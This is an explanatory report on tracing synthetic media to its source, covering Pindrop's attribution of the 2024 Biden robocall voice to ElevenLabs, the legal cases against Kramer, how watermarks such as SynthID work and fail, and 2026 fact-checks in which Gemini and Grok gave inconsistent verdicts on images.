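Pindrop published its result on January 25, four days after the calls, in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). Balasubramaniyan is the company's chief executive, and the post is partly an advertisement for its product.

Pindrop's software filtered silence, noise and music out of a 39-second clip and reduced the sound to 8,000 samples a second to match phone audio. It then split the clip into 155 quarter-second segments and scored each from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (live). After the first two seconds, the score fell below Pindrop's cut-off of 0.3 and stayed there.

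The traces were strongest in phrases with many hissing consonants, such as "New Hampshire presidential preference primary". They were also strong in words Biden has probably never said, such as the instruction to press two, but weak in "What a bunch of malarkey", a favorite phrase of his.

The scores showed only that the voice was synthetic. To find the generator, Pindrop compared the clip's embedding, which it calls a "fakeprint", with samples from 122 speech generators. It reported a 99% likelihood that the source was ElevenLabs "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using similar components". Pindrop then ran the audio through ElevenLabs' own public classifier, which put the likelihood that ElevenLabs had made the clip at 84%.

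### Why the same classifier returned 84% and 2%

Two news organizations got a very different number from ElevenLabs' tool, using copies of the call that they had obtained from the New Hampshire attorney general's office. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) tested theirs for Bloomberg in January. *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024) reports a test in March by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which also used some detectors from other developers.

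| Tester | Copy of the call | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Attorney general's | ElevenLabs' classifier | 2% likely to be ElevenLabs |
| Tuquero | Attorney general's | ElevenLabs' classifier | 2%, "very unlikely" |
| Balasubramaniyan | Pindrop's cleaned audio | ElevenLabs' classifier | 84% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Pindrop's cleaned audio | ElevenLabs' classifier | 84% |
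| Tuquero | Attorney general's | AI or Not | "Likely human" |
| Tuquero | Attorney general's | DeepFake-O-Meter | 69.7% likely to be AI-generated |

The tool was the same, so the difference must have come from the audio. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum explained that the classifier could recognize the company's output only in the raw file, and Balasubramaniyan agreed. In January, nobody outside the scheme had that file, only recordings of the phone calls.

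Pindrop's cleaning removed silence and background noise, but filtering cannot have restored the frequencies lost in the phone network. The head of the company behind AI or Not blamed noise for that tool's wrong answer, so noise and silence are the most likely reason for most of the gap. Pindrop may instead have started from a better recording, as Tuquero could not establish whether Pindrop's file was the same one.

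The two 2% results count as one piece of evidence because both copies came from the same office. Siwei Lyu, a media-forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, ran a copy of the call through ElevenLabs' classifier and concluded that the company's software had probably made it.

The provider's tool was wrong about the provider's own product, with apparent confidence. A company relying on that result could have denied making the recording in good faith, so anyone who asks a provider whether a fake is its own may get an honest but wrong answer.

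### What "99%" means

Pindrop's 99% describes how closely the clip matched ElevenLabs samples in its collection, compared with samples from the other generators. Pindrop published no false attribution rate for the method, on phone recordings or any others, so the figure doesn't show that Pindrop would be wrong about such clips only one time in a hundred. The company also didn't report which generator came second, or how far behind it was.

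Tracing can produce two close candidates. In October 2024, Pindrop traced several cloned celebrity voices in a public service announcement about election deepfakes and named ElevenLabs as the most likely generator, "with PlayHT as a close alternative".

The phrase "similar components" is as important as the number because it extends Pindrop's claim to a family of generators, of which ElevenLabs is the best known. A different service with the same kind of vocoder might leave much the same trace. Audio from a generator outside the 122 could also have matched ElevenLabs because its true source was not among the options.

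Pindrop's match was more likely to be correct because ElevenLabs was popular, just as a match to an image generator is less likely to be correct if few people use it. Lyu told Bloomberg that ElevenLabs' classifier was among the first he tried on any suspect audio because so many people used the company's software. The 84% result added some support because it came from another company's tool, but that tool analyzed audio that Pindrop had processed.

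On February 23, 2024, Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs, confirming Pindrop's attribution. One correct attribution doesn't show how often the method is right, and Pindrop has an interest in publicizing its successes.

### From the generator to an account

ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings the same week and began to investigate. A person familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that the company traced the recording to the user who had created it and suspended their account. ElevenLabs would not comment on specific incidents.

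The company has not publicly explained how it found the account. The wording of the message was widely reported, so a search of stored text inputs might have been enough. ElevenLabs also required payment by credit card for voice cloning, which would have given the company a name for the account. Its rules allowed clones of politicians only where listeners could clearly tell that the clip was parody, and the robocall plainly did not meet that condition.

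Pindrop's identification of ElevenLabs as the generator gave the company more reason to search, even though its own classifier gave it a reason not to. But the account belonged to Carpenter, who made the recording, so it could lead to Kramer only through him. Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether ElevenLabs had passed any payment details to the New Hampshire authorities.

### The trail that reached Kramer

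Carpenter later stated in a court declaration that Kramer told him by phone that nobody could trace the call because Kramer had spoofed the number. The call could still be traced, because spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen, but each phone company keeps a record of who handed it the call. In a traceback, an industry group asks each company in turn for that record, working backwards until it reaches the first company.

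| Date in 2024 | What happened | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Sullivan reports the calls to the attorney general's office | Voters who rang her number |
| January 25 | Pindrop names ElevenLabs | Forensic comparison |
| By January 27 | ElevenLabs suspends the account, by Bloomberg's account | The provider's own investigation |
| January 31 | The traceback group tells the FCC that the calls entered the network through Lingo Telecom, whose customer was Life Corporation | Phone companies' records |
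| February 6 | The FCC orders Lingo to stop, and New Hampshire does the same to Life | Traceback |
| February 7 | Life tells the FCC that its sister company Voice Broadcasting placed the calls for Kramer | Response to a subpoena |
| February 23 | Carpenter tells NBC News that he made the recording for Kramer | The maker's own account |
| February 26 | Kramer publicly accepts responsibility | His own statement |

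The FCC had Kramer's name by February 7, 17 days after the calls and more than two weeks before Carpenter spoke out. Tracing the calls to him did not require knowing which generator made the voice. The rest of the FCC's evidence came from a recorded interview with Kramer on February 29 and from emails, text messages and payment records that he, Carpenter and the phone companies produced under subpoena.

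Pindrop has written that its result allowed further investigation by journalists, fact-checkers and law enforcement. This is fair for journalists, since the finding became part of the news coverage. The FCC's order offers little support for the claim about law enforcement. It cites Pindrop in only one footnote, alongside the NBC News report of Carpenter's account, for the statement that Carpenter used ElevenLabs.

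New Hampshire's case file might contain more information. On February 6, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced subpoenas to Life, Lingo and "multiple other entities". It did not name the others, which could have included ElevenLabs.

### The FCC's penalties

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly sending misleading caller ID information in order to defraud or cause harm. The agency multiplied a base fine of $1,000 by the 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the result because the conduct was so serious.

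As the FCC noted, a violation of this law does not depend on what the caller says. Kramer would also have broken it if he had hired a human impressionist and used Sullivan's number in the same way. The cloned voice helped prove intent because it showed that he wanted voters to believe the president was speaking. To use it as evidence of intent, the FCC needed to know that the voice was fake, which the White House had confirmed the day after the calls and Kramer admitted. The FCC did not need to know which company's software had produced the voice.

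Lingo, the first carrier to handle many of the calls, faced a separate charge. American carriers must digitally sign calls to vouch for the caller's number, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. Lingo gave some of the robocalls the highest rating, an "A-level" attestation, assuring other carriers that the customer had the right to use Sullivan's number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million. It also agreed to check its customers more thoroughly and, as CyberScoop reported, to hire a senior manager who understood the signing rules.

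Kramer had 30 days to pay his own fine, after which the Justice Department was to collect it, according to CyberScoop. In December 2025 he was still refusing to pay, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Collecting became harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court made clear that an FCC fine of this type is only an initial, non-binding finding. According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), the Justice Department must sue the person in federal court, where the case starts afresh. Until the department sues Kramer and wins, he cannot be forced to pay the $6 million.

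### An acquittal and a civil judgment

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him of all 22, as reported in NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

At trial, Kramer admitted that he had orchestrated the calls and testified that he meant them as a warning about AI, which he called "my one good deed this year". He argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll, since the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it and Biden was not on the ballot. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't know whether that argument decided the case. Better forensic evidence of who made the calls, or with what tool, would have made no difference, because it could only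 have proved what Kramer conceded.

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, did better in a civil suit it filed in March 2024 with three voters who had received the call. They sued Kramer, Lingo and Life, and later added Voice Broadcasting. Their claims relied on the Voting Rights Act's ban on voter intimidation, a federal law against unsolicited calls with artificial voices, and two New Hampshire laws on political calls.

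The plaintiffs agreed to drop their claims against Lingo in March 2025. Life and Voice Broadcasting then accepted a court-approved settlement requiring them to adopt a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer never answered the suit. Under federal rules, a defendant who defaults concedes the facts in the complaint, so the court did not have to examine any forensic evidence.

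In October 2025, a magistrate judge explained the reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). The acquittal did not bar the civil claims, because they arose under different laws and required only that the facts be more likely than not true. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the federal phone law and $2,000 under the state laws. The judge tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, citing the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence.

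The court entered judgment the next month on all four claims. It also barred Kramer from running deceptive robocall schemes to frighten voters away from any election in the United States, according to Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*. Kramer has said he will not pay the voters either and has dismissed the lawsuit as a publicity stunt.

### Why nobody sued ElevenLabs

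Neither ElevenLabs nor Carpenter was a defendant in any of these proceedings. The plaintiffs knew which generator Carpenter had used. The League of Women Voters named ElevenLabs in its complaint, filed three weeks after his interview, and described its software as publicly available.

The laws in the case explain the omission better than any gap in the evidence does. They apply to people who falsify caller ID, intimidate voters, place calls with artificial voices or hide who is behind a political message. Kramer did these things or had others do them for him, and the phone companies carried the calls. ElevenLabs had supplied a voice to a customer who broke its rules. None of the laws the League cited placed a duty on the provider, such as blocking clones of candidates. The account suspension is the only reported consequence on the generator's side.

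## Invisible watermarks and what they identify

ElevenLabs' classifier failed to recognize the company's own software in a recording of a phone call. A provider that wants to recognize its output later can add a watermark to everything its generator makes, rather than rely on accidental traces. The watermark is designed to survive compression and editing. Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao now share one such system, Google's SynthID. In Google's tests, the detector found the mark in more than 99% of damaged images. An investigator can often learn from a positive result which company's tool processed a file, but not which model.

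### Embedding a mark and reading it back

A watermarking scheme has an embedder, which adds the signal, and a detector, which looks for it. Some embedders work while the model is generating, for example by arranging the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. This need not lower the quality of any single picture, but the pictures may become less varied, and the detector may have to run the diffusion process backwards, which takes a lot of computation. Other embedders work on the finished picture, so they can be used with any model's output, but they slightly change the pixels.

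Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* why Google DeepMind chose to watermark images after they are generated. Google has many generators and keeps replacing them. If each had its own kind of watermark, a checker might have to run a separate detector for each generator.

SynthID's embedder and detector are neural networks, and engineers train them together by repeating four steps:

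1. The embedder *f* takes a picture *x* and produces *f*(*x*), a copy with small changes to its pixels.
2. The training program applies random damage, τ, to both versions, such as cropping, compression or a color filter.
3. The detector *g* judges whether each damaged version contains the mark.
4. The program adjusts both networks to reduce their errors, while keeping the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) below a limit, ε.

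The engineers choose *f* and *g* to minimize the average of ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε. Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, +1 means "marked", −1 means "unmarked", and *d* measures how different two pictures look. A larger ε would allow a stronger mark that survives more damage, but viewers might notice it. Longer messages are also harder to hide.

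The detector produces a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which an image counts as marked. They run the detector on many images they know are unmarked and set the threshold so that only a small share exceed it. A lower threshold would catch more damaged marks but also flag more unmarked images.

### How many bits have to match

Many schemes detect the mark through its payload, the string of bits that it carries. The provider picks a secret string, called a key, and embeds it in every picture. The detector reads the same number of bits from a suspect picture and counts how many agree with the key. In an unmarked picture, each bit should agree only by chance, like a coin flip. For a key of *n* bits and a threshold of *t* matches, the false-positive rate is:

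FPR = Σ C(*n*, *k*) / 2ⁿ, summed over *k* from *t* to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* bits agree. Suppose the key has 48 bits and the detector requires at least 41 matches. There are 73,629,072 ways to match exactly 41 bits, 12,271,512 ways to match 42, and 1,925,357 ways to match 43 or more. The total is about 88 million of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible patterns. The false-positive rate is therefore 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 3 in 10 million.

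If the provider gives each of 1,000 customers a different key and the detector compares the suspect picture with all of them, an unmarked picture has 1,000 chances to match. The probability that it matches at least one key is 1 − (1 − 3.1 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. A false match is also worse than in plain detection, because it points to a customer who had nothing to do with the picture.

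The provider can raise the threshold to compensate, but then it misses damaged marks. The last column of this table assumes that editing flips each bit with 10% probability.

| Keys compared | Matches required, out of 48 | Chance that an unmarked picture matches some key | Chance that a damaged picture still matches its own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 3 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1,000 | 41 | 3 in 10,000 | 90% |
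| 1,000 | 45 | 7 in 100 million | 28% |
| 1 million | 41 | 27% | 90% |
| 1 million | 47 | 2 in 10 million | 4% |

A provider could be sure that a widely reposted picture carries its watermark and still be unable to tell which of a million users made it.

The true false-positive rate can differ from the one the formula gives. Gowal and colleagues cite earlier research in which the bits a detector read from unmarked images did not behave like fair coin flips. They prefer to measure the rate by collecting *n* unmarked images, counting how many score at least as high as the suspect image, adding one, and dividing by *n* + 1. If 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score that high, the result is 5 in 10,000. A similar comparison with marked images lets the detector abstain in doubtful cases. Strong claims require a lot of data, since supporting a rate of 3 in 10 million would take more than three million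 unmarked images.

### What SynthID's payload is for

SynthID's detector produces one score for whether the mark is present and separate scores for the payload bits. It can therefore find a mark without any key to compare, and needs the payload only for further information. Gowal and colleagues write that when several companies use SynthID as a service, payloads have to distinguish between them. The payload can therefore identify a provider, but the presence of a SynthID mark alone does not.

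SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. In a hypothetical layout, an embedder could use eight bits to number 256 companies, write each bit 17 times, and let the detector take a majority vote. SynthID-O's detector read 89.5% of bits correctly in its hardest category of tests, which combined several kinds of damage at full strength. If errors struck bits independently at that rate, the detector would misread the company number in roughly one picture in 7,000. Numbering a million users takes 20 bits, which leaves room for only six copies of each bit. A provider can therefore make its own number far more durable than its users' numbers.

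### Reported robustness

Google's team tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, using 30 kinds of everyday damage such as rotation, noise, compression and overlaid text. They set the detector's threshold so that an average of 0.1% of unmarked images would trigger it under the strongest damage, then ran the same tests on rival schemes.

| Scheme | Developer | Payload in bits | Marks found, damage of random strength | Marks found, damage at full strength |
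|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | Google | 136 | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| Watermark Anything | Meta | 32 | 91% | 83% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | Meta | 256 | 89% | 77% |
| TrustMark (better of two variants) | Adobe | 100 | 79% | 69% |
| InvisMark | Microsoft | 100 | 70% | 60% |

At full strength, SynthID-O's advantage was largest when the team combined several kinds of damage. Detection rates were then 98% for SynthID-O, 56% for Watermark Anything and about 31% for Video Seal. People who rated 1,000 generated images also noticed the fewest flaws from SynthID-O.

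Google ran the comparison itself, on a version of SynthID that it sells to others, and simulated the damage instead of collecting pictures that had circulated online. Even so, the gap between watermarks and forensic fingerprints is large. In the earlier example of a generator that made 100 of 10,000 fakes, a forensic match with a 3% false attribution rate was right about 24% of the time. At SynthID-O's benchmark rates, the detector would correctly flag nearly all of the 100 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so a match would be right about 91% of the time.

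Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy rates in the documents behind Google's public checker, though Google concedes there that in very rare cases the system flags content that nobody watermarked. Even rare errors could add up, because Google reports a million verification requests a day. If all of those requests were for unmarked files and the benchmark's 0.1% false-positive rate applied, the checker would produce 1,000 false alarms a day.

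SynthID marks the pixels of a video, as it does for images, and the frequency components of sound. Google's checker reports which segments of a clip carry the mark, so an investigator can learn, for example, that only the middle of a speech is suspect. The tests above cover only still images, so they don't show whether the audio mark would survive a phone network like the one that carried the Biden robocall.

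### Meta's open schemes

Meta has published the software for its watermarks. Watermark Anything can mark separate areas of one picture, which would help with a composite in which only one part, such as the envelope, is synthetic. Video Seal, designed mainly for video, has almost twice the payload of SynthID-O. When Gowal and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2025, Meta had no public tool for checking its watermarks.

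Publishing an embedder also makes a mark weaker evidence of its source. Anyone can run Meta's Video Seal on any picture, so its mark shows only that somebody used the software, unless the payload matches a key that one company keeps secret. Google's team similarly concludes that open watermarking models in general make false positives a bigger concern and payloads that depend on private keys more important.

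### Which checker reads whose mark

For most of 2026, the answer a person got about a file depended on where they uploaded it. Google had opened its SynthID Detector portal in 2025 only to journalists, researchers and other selected testers. At that time, NVIDIA was Google's first partner for the watermark and used it on videos from its Cosmos model, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that the general public could check for images made with Google's AI in the Gemini app from November 2025. Google extended the check to Search and Chrome in 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio to Search*.

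In May 2026 OpenAI began putting SynthID into its images and released its own checking page, and in July it added audio. Google and OpenAI now used the same watermarking technology, but neither company's everyday tool recognized the other's output. Gemini could fail to detect SynthID in an OpenAI image that contained it.

*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on October 7 that anyone could use the portal. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reported that the portal covers Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon".

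| Checker | SynthID marks it reads | What a positive SynthID result identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, Search and Chrome | Google's | Google, but no model |
| OpenAI's checking page and developer interface | OpenAI's | OpenAI, but no model |
| SynthID Detector portal | Google's, OpenAI's, NVIDIA's and Kakao's | Google, in the published example; a tool that uses SynthID, in the general explanation |

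The portal's result is the least clear of the three. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) reproduces an example, "This media was made with Google AI", which identifies the company. But according to Rijo, Google's general explanation of a positive result refers only to an AI model that uses SynthID. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* shows the same example and none for a partner's watermark. The payload could distinguish between partners, but an investigator shouldn't assume that the portal reports which one it was.

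If the portal reports a mark, the investigator can narrow down its source by running the file through OpenAI's checker and Gemini. A positive result from OpenAI's checker identifies OpenAI. If both find nothing, the remaining candidates are NVIDIA and Kakao, but that inference is weaker because a damaged mark might meet one detector's threshold and fail another's.

None of these SynthID results identifies the model. Even OpenAI's developer interface, which can give the model's name when it finds a signed record, returns only "detected" or "not detected" for SynthID. A watermark's payload could hold a model number, and Gowal and colleagues mention using the payload to serve different generators, so a provider may be able to read more from its own watermark than it shows the public.

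ElevenLabs' use of SynthID is uncertain. In May, InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had named it among the companies adopting SynthID, but the portal's October list omits it. Until Google clarifies this, a negative result from the portal does not rule out ElevenLabs as the source of a cloned voice. InfoQ also describes a separate Google service, the Content Detection API, which looks for pixel artifacts and covers other companies' models. A result from that service is forensic detection and should not be reported as a watermark match.

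Access still has limits. Portal users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google forbids automated bulk checks and caps daily use. The Gemini app allows about ten images a day. An election monitor therefore can't submit 5,000 suspicious posts at once. Such limits also help protect the watermark, since Gowal and colleagues list restricting queries among the defenses against people who probe a detector to defeat it. OpenAI offers automated checks through its developer interface, but only for its own marks.

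### What a positive result supports

OpenAI now describes a positive result more cautiously than it first did. In June 2026, its help page stated that if its checker found a mark, "the image was generated by OpenAI tools". OpenAI now says the content was "likely processed by an OpenAI tool", which is more accurate. In the invented car-park case, somebody could have made the bribe scene with a downloaded model and then asked ChatGPT to brighten it. The image would carry an authentic OpenAI mark even though OpenAI had not produced the deception.

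The portal shows which segments of a video or audio clip carry the mark, but for images it reports only whether a mark exists. A positive result for a photograph therefore doesn't show whether the whole scene was generated or only part of it was edited. A fact-checker has to look for an earlier copy, or for signs of where the editing took place, before calling the scene fabricated. The result still justifies asking the company for its records.

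### What a negative result supports

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real, but it can be strong evidence that a particular provider's tool didn't make it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that ChatGPT made a picture, and that ChatGPT's mark would still be readable in 95% of copies like this one. Finding no mark lowers the chance to about 5%. If the maker probably tried to remove the mark, and 20% of marks would survive, the chance falls only to 44%.

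Google's Gemini help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, overstates what a missing watermark shows. It tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the image. The same page acknowledges that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations, and that the result can be unclear in cases such as very simple pictures without enough detail to hold a mark and edits too small to leave one. Gowal and colleagues add that a provider may choose not to watermark nearly uniform images. A plain graphic with a false polling date could therefore come from a service that watermarks its images and still have no watermark.

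Which copy investigators check matters as much here as it did for the robocall. Google asks portal users to upload the highest-quality file available, and asks people checking screenshots in Gemini to crop tightly around the picture. Investigators should also record the date of each check, because Google can update the detector at any time and a later version might find a mark that an earlier one missed. Updating the embedder would not fix weaknesses in the marks on existing pictures.

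### Removal and forgery

People can deliberately degrade or remove watermarks. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes in an overview for fact-checkers that internet users have built tools that they say can strip SynthID. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks slow and expensive. Their robustness figures measure everyday damage, so they don't show how often a watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

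Forgery is the more serious risk for providers. If someone put OpenAI's mark on a fake that OpenAI's tools didn't make or edit, journalists could blame the company, and a regulator might open an inquiry. OpenAI's best defense would be its own records, but those might have been deleted, and outsiders would have to take the company's word for what was in them. A politician could also cite a forged mark on a genuine photo as proof that real misconduct was invented.

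SynthID has some protection against this. Its designers train the embedder to fit each mark to its picture, which makes the mark harder to copy to another image. They also suggest searching the provider's past outputs, so that a suspect file would count as the provider's only if it carried the right payload and resembled a stored picture. Records of past outputs cost money to keep, and chance resemblances become more common as the database grows, so a provider would probably delete the records after a set period. A forged mark on a fake that appeared after the deletion would be much harder to disprove.

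## Watermark checks on political images in 2026

Google measured the accuracy of its SynthID watermark on photographs that its own team had marked and then damaged. In 2026 journalists tried watermark checks on political fakes that had already spread online. The checks found marks in a fake hospital photo of Senator Mitch McConnell and a fake picture of ballot fraud in California, and linked each image to a company. Google's chatbot Gemini gave three incompatible answers about a doctored arrest photo that the White House posted, and nobody has established which tool altered it. The only error pattern anyone has identified was in how Gemini reported results, not in the watermark. Coverage of these cases mentions no platform or AI company acting against a fake or the account behind it.

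### The White House's altered arrest photo

On January 22, 2026, the Trump administration announced the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest inside a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photo of the arrest on X at 10:21 a.m., in which Levy Armstrong's face is expressionless. At 10:54 the White House account posted a version in which she is sobbing, without disclosing the change. The altered picture had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

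Comparing the picture with the original was enough to show that it was false, without a watermark. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest*, laid one version over the other for the fact-checking site Lead Stories and found that the officer's body, the background and even the blur over the officer's face were the same in both. This method requires an original, which was available here because Noem had posted one.

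The tool behind the change was harder to identify. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) first reported that it was Google's. The news site had uploaded the image from the White House post, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photo to Gemini and asked whether SynthID detected Google's AI. According to Gemini's response, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and Noem's photo appeared to be the original.

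Google then told the reporters that it could not reproduce the result. They tried twice more that day, according to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026). On the first retry, Gemini called the White House image an authentic photograph. Less than an hour later, it said that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google AI, though another company's AI might have been involved.

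The second answer was wrong because of an error by the chatbot. Gemini did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's photo but not the one the reporters were asking about.

Gemini's first and third answers both cited SynthID but contradicted each other. The Intercept could not tell whether the first test had found a mark that wasn't there or the third had missed a real one. But a detector normally gives the same score each time it processes the same file, so unless Google changed the detector that afternoon, at least one answer probably misreported the score. The first may have been wrong, because the chat contained both versions of the photo and Gemini could have inferred the alteration by comparing them.

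Google never explained the discrepancy. It kept asking for the exact wording of the first prompt, which the reporters had not saved. They gave the company the files and a description of the prompt so it could search its logs, and a spokesperson eventually replied that Google had nothing to share with them. Two days after publication, The Intercept revised the article and its headline.

Other tests could not identify the tool either. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, The New York Times ran both photos through a Resemble.AI detector, which found signs of manipulation only in the White House version. Times reporters then asked Gemini and Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter Noem's photo, and both produced pictures nearly identical to the White House's.

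### When Gemini repeated the first answer

In July, while checking a video, Lead Stories found a fault in how Gemini reports SynthID watermarks. Gemini reported a mark in the file at first and none in later chats, according to Schenk's *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*.

Schenk, a co-founder of the site, repeated the check with files of known origin. Schenk used Gemini to make a picture of a confused robot and animate it into a short video, then took a photo and a video of a confused-looking person. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again. Two chats began with a real file and two with an AI-generated one.

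In all four, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result. It reported a genuine photo uploaded after a fake as watermarked, and a fake uploaded after a genuine photo as unwatermarked. This also happened with files of different types, such as an unmarked image followed by a marked video. Several colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. After each question, Gemini briefly displayed a notice that it was connecting to a detection tool, so users had no warning of the fault.

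The first answer in each chat was correct, so the detector was probably working. Schenk suspects that the fault came from building the detector into a chatbot, and notes that OpenAI offers its checker as a separate website. Schenk advised readers to start a new chat for every file until Google fixed the problem. On July 16 Google told Lead Stories that a fix had reached users worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm it.

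It isn't clear when the fault began, so fact-checks from before July 16 that relied on the second or third file in a Gemini chat are worth repeating.

The July fault doesn't fully account for The Intercept's results in January. In July, Gemini repeated one answer for every file in a chat, but in January it gave different answers within a single chat. The fault could explain the third answer if Noem's unmarked photo came first in that chat, but The Intercept did not publish the order of its uploads. Lead Stories archived its chats, so anyone can see which file came first and what Gemini replied.

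### The fake hospital photo of Mitch McConnell

Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky was hospitalized on June 14, 2026, and rarely appeared in public over the following weeks. In early July, a picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on X and Reddit. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes had found a SynthID watermark in the picture by July 8.

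The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) treated the case as a triumph for Google's technology. The article did not name the company whose generator had made the picture, and a reader could easily have concluded that it was Google.

In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) ran the image through OpenAI's own checker, which found a SynthID watermark and linked it to OpenAI's tools. SynthID is Google's watermark, but OpenAI had been adding it to its images since May, so a journalist who reports a SynthID match needs to say which checker found it.

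The SynthID watermark predates 2025, which both articles also gave as its launch year. Google announced the detector portal that year, but Gizmodo noted that the company had developed the watermark a couple of years before letting ordinary users check images for it. This matters to investigators because a picture made before 2025 could also carry the mark.

The mark alone showed only that an OpenAI tool had processed the picture. Payne also noticed tubes that merged into the gown and face, machines with illogical shapes, and a blurry hand. Searches turned up no credible news report of the scene. Together, this evidence makes it much more likely that AI generated the whole scene than that somebody retouched a real photo.

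The image that Payne examined came from a post on X, so the mark had evidently survived being uploaded there. The Next Web reported that it had also survived screenshots. That may be true of this image, but in a tiny test by eWeek's writer, OpenAI's checker recognized an original ChatGPT image and missed a screenshot of it. The test's other misses were predictable, since Gemini and OpenAI's checker each checked only for their own company's marks.

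### A real photo of McConnell

On July 12 McConnell's office released a photo of the senator in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, and others suggested that AI had generated parts of it, while some users insisted it was from a 2023 hospital stay. Grok repeated the 2023 claim as fact.

In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) checked the photo for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Google's and OpenAI's tools found no watermark. Because a missing watermark proves little, PolitiFact also consulted two forensic experts, Matthew Stamm of Drexel University, who analyzed the pixels, and Hany Farid, whose team at the company GetReal Security examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI.

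The best evidence against the 2023 theory was the newspaper McConnell is holding in the photo, which a Washington Post reporter matched to that paper's sports page for July 12, 2026. PolitiFact also found no copy of the photo online from before that day.

Grok's answer shows why a chatbot's opinion of whether a picture is real is weak evidence. Gizmodo reported that people often ask Grok whether a photo is AI-generated and that it is frequently wrong. Gemini could run a real detector, but users had to trust that it had done so and had reported the result correctly. In January, Gemini called a doctored photo authentic without citing a detector result.

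### The "California voter" at the ballot box

On June 5, 2026, amid unsubstantiated claims that California's primary was rigged, social media users shared a picture of a blue-haired person holding several folded papers in front of a ballot box. One post on X placed the scene in Glendale. Posts on Facebook and Threads suggested that the person was voting under several identities.

Three days later, *Image of a blue-haired person does not show ‘California voter’ committing fraud* (Tuquero, 2026) gave the claim PolitiFact's harshest false rating. The picture still had Gemini's logo in the bottom right corner. When PolitiFact uploaded it to Gemini, the chatbot also flagged it as generated or edited by Google's AI. The lettering on the ballot box was warped and misspelled, and no news report described such an incident.

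Google's logo and its SynthID watermark support each other. Anyone can paste a logo onto a picture, but a SynthID watermark is much harder to forge. People can see the logo without asking a chatbot, so the finding would hold even if Gemini had misreported the watermark.

Whoever spread the picture had not cropped out the logo. In March, PolitiFact (2026) had also found Gemini's logo on some fake images of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran. Cases like these are easy for a watermark checker because nobody has tried to hide the source, so they give little idea of how it would perform on a fake whose maker had.

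Snopes (2026) says in its August newsletter that it uses SynthID in almost all of its articles debunking fake images, mainly because it is convenient. It advises against relying on SynthID alone.

### What followed the checks

The table lists what the coverage reports beyond the fact-checks themselves.

| Picture | Action by a platform | Response from the AI company | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
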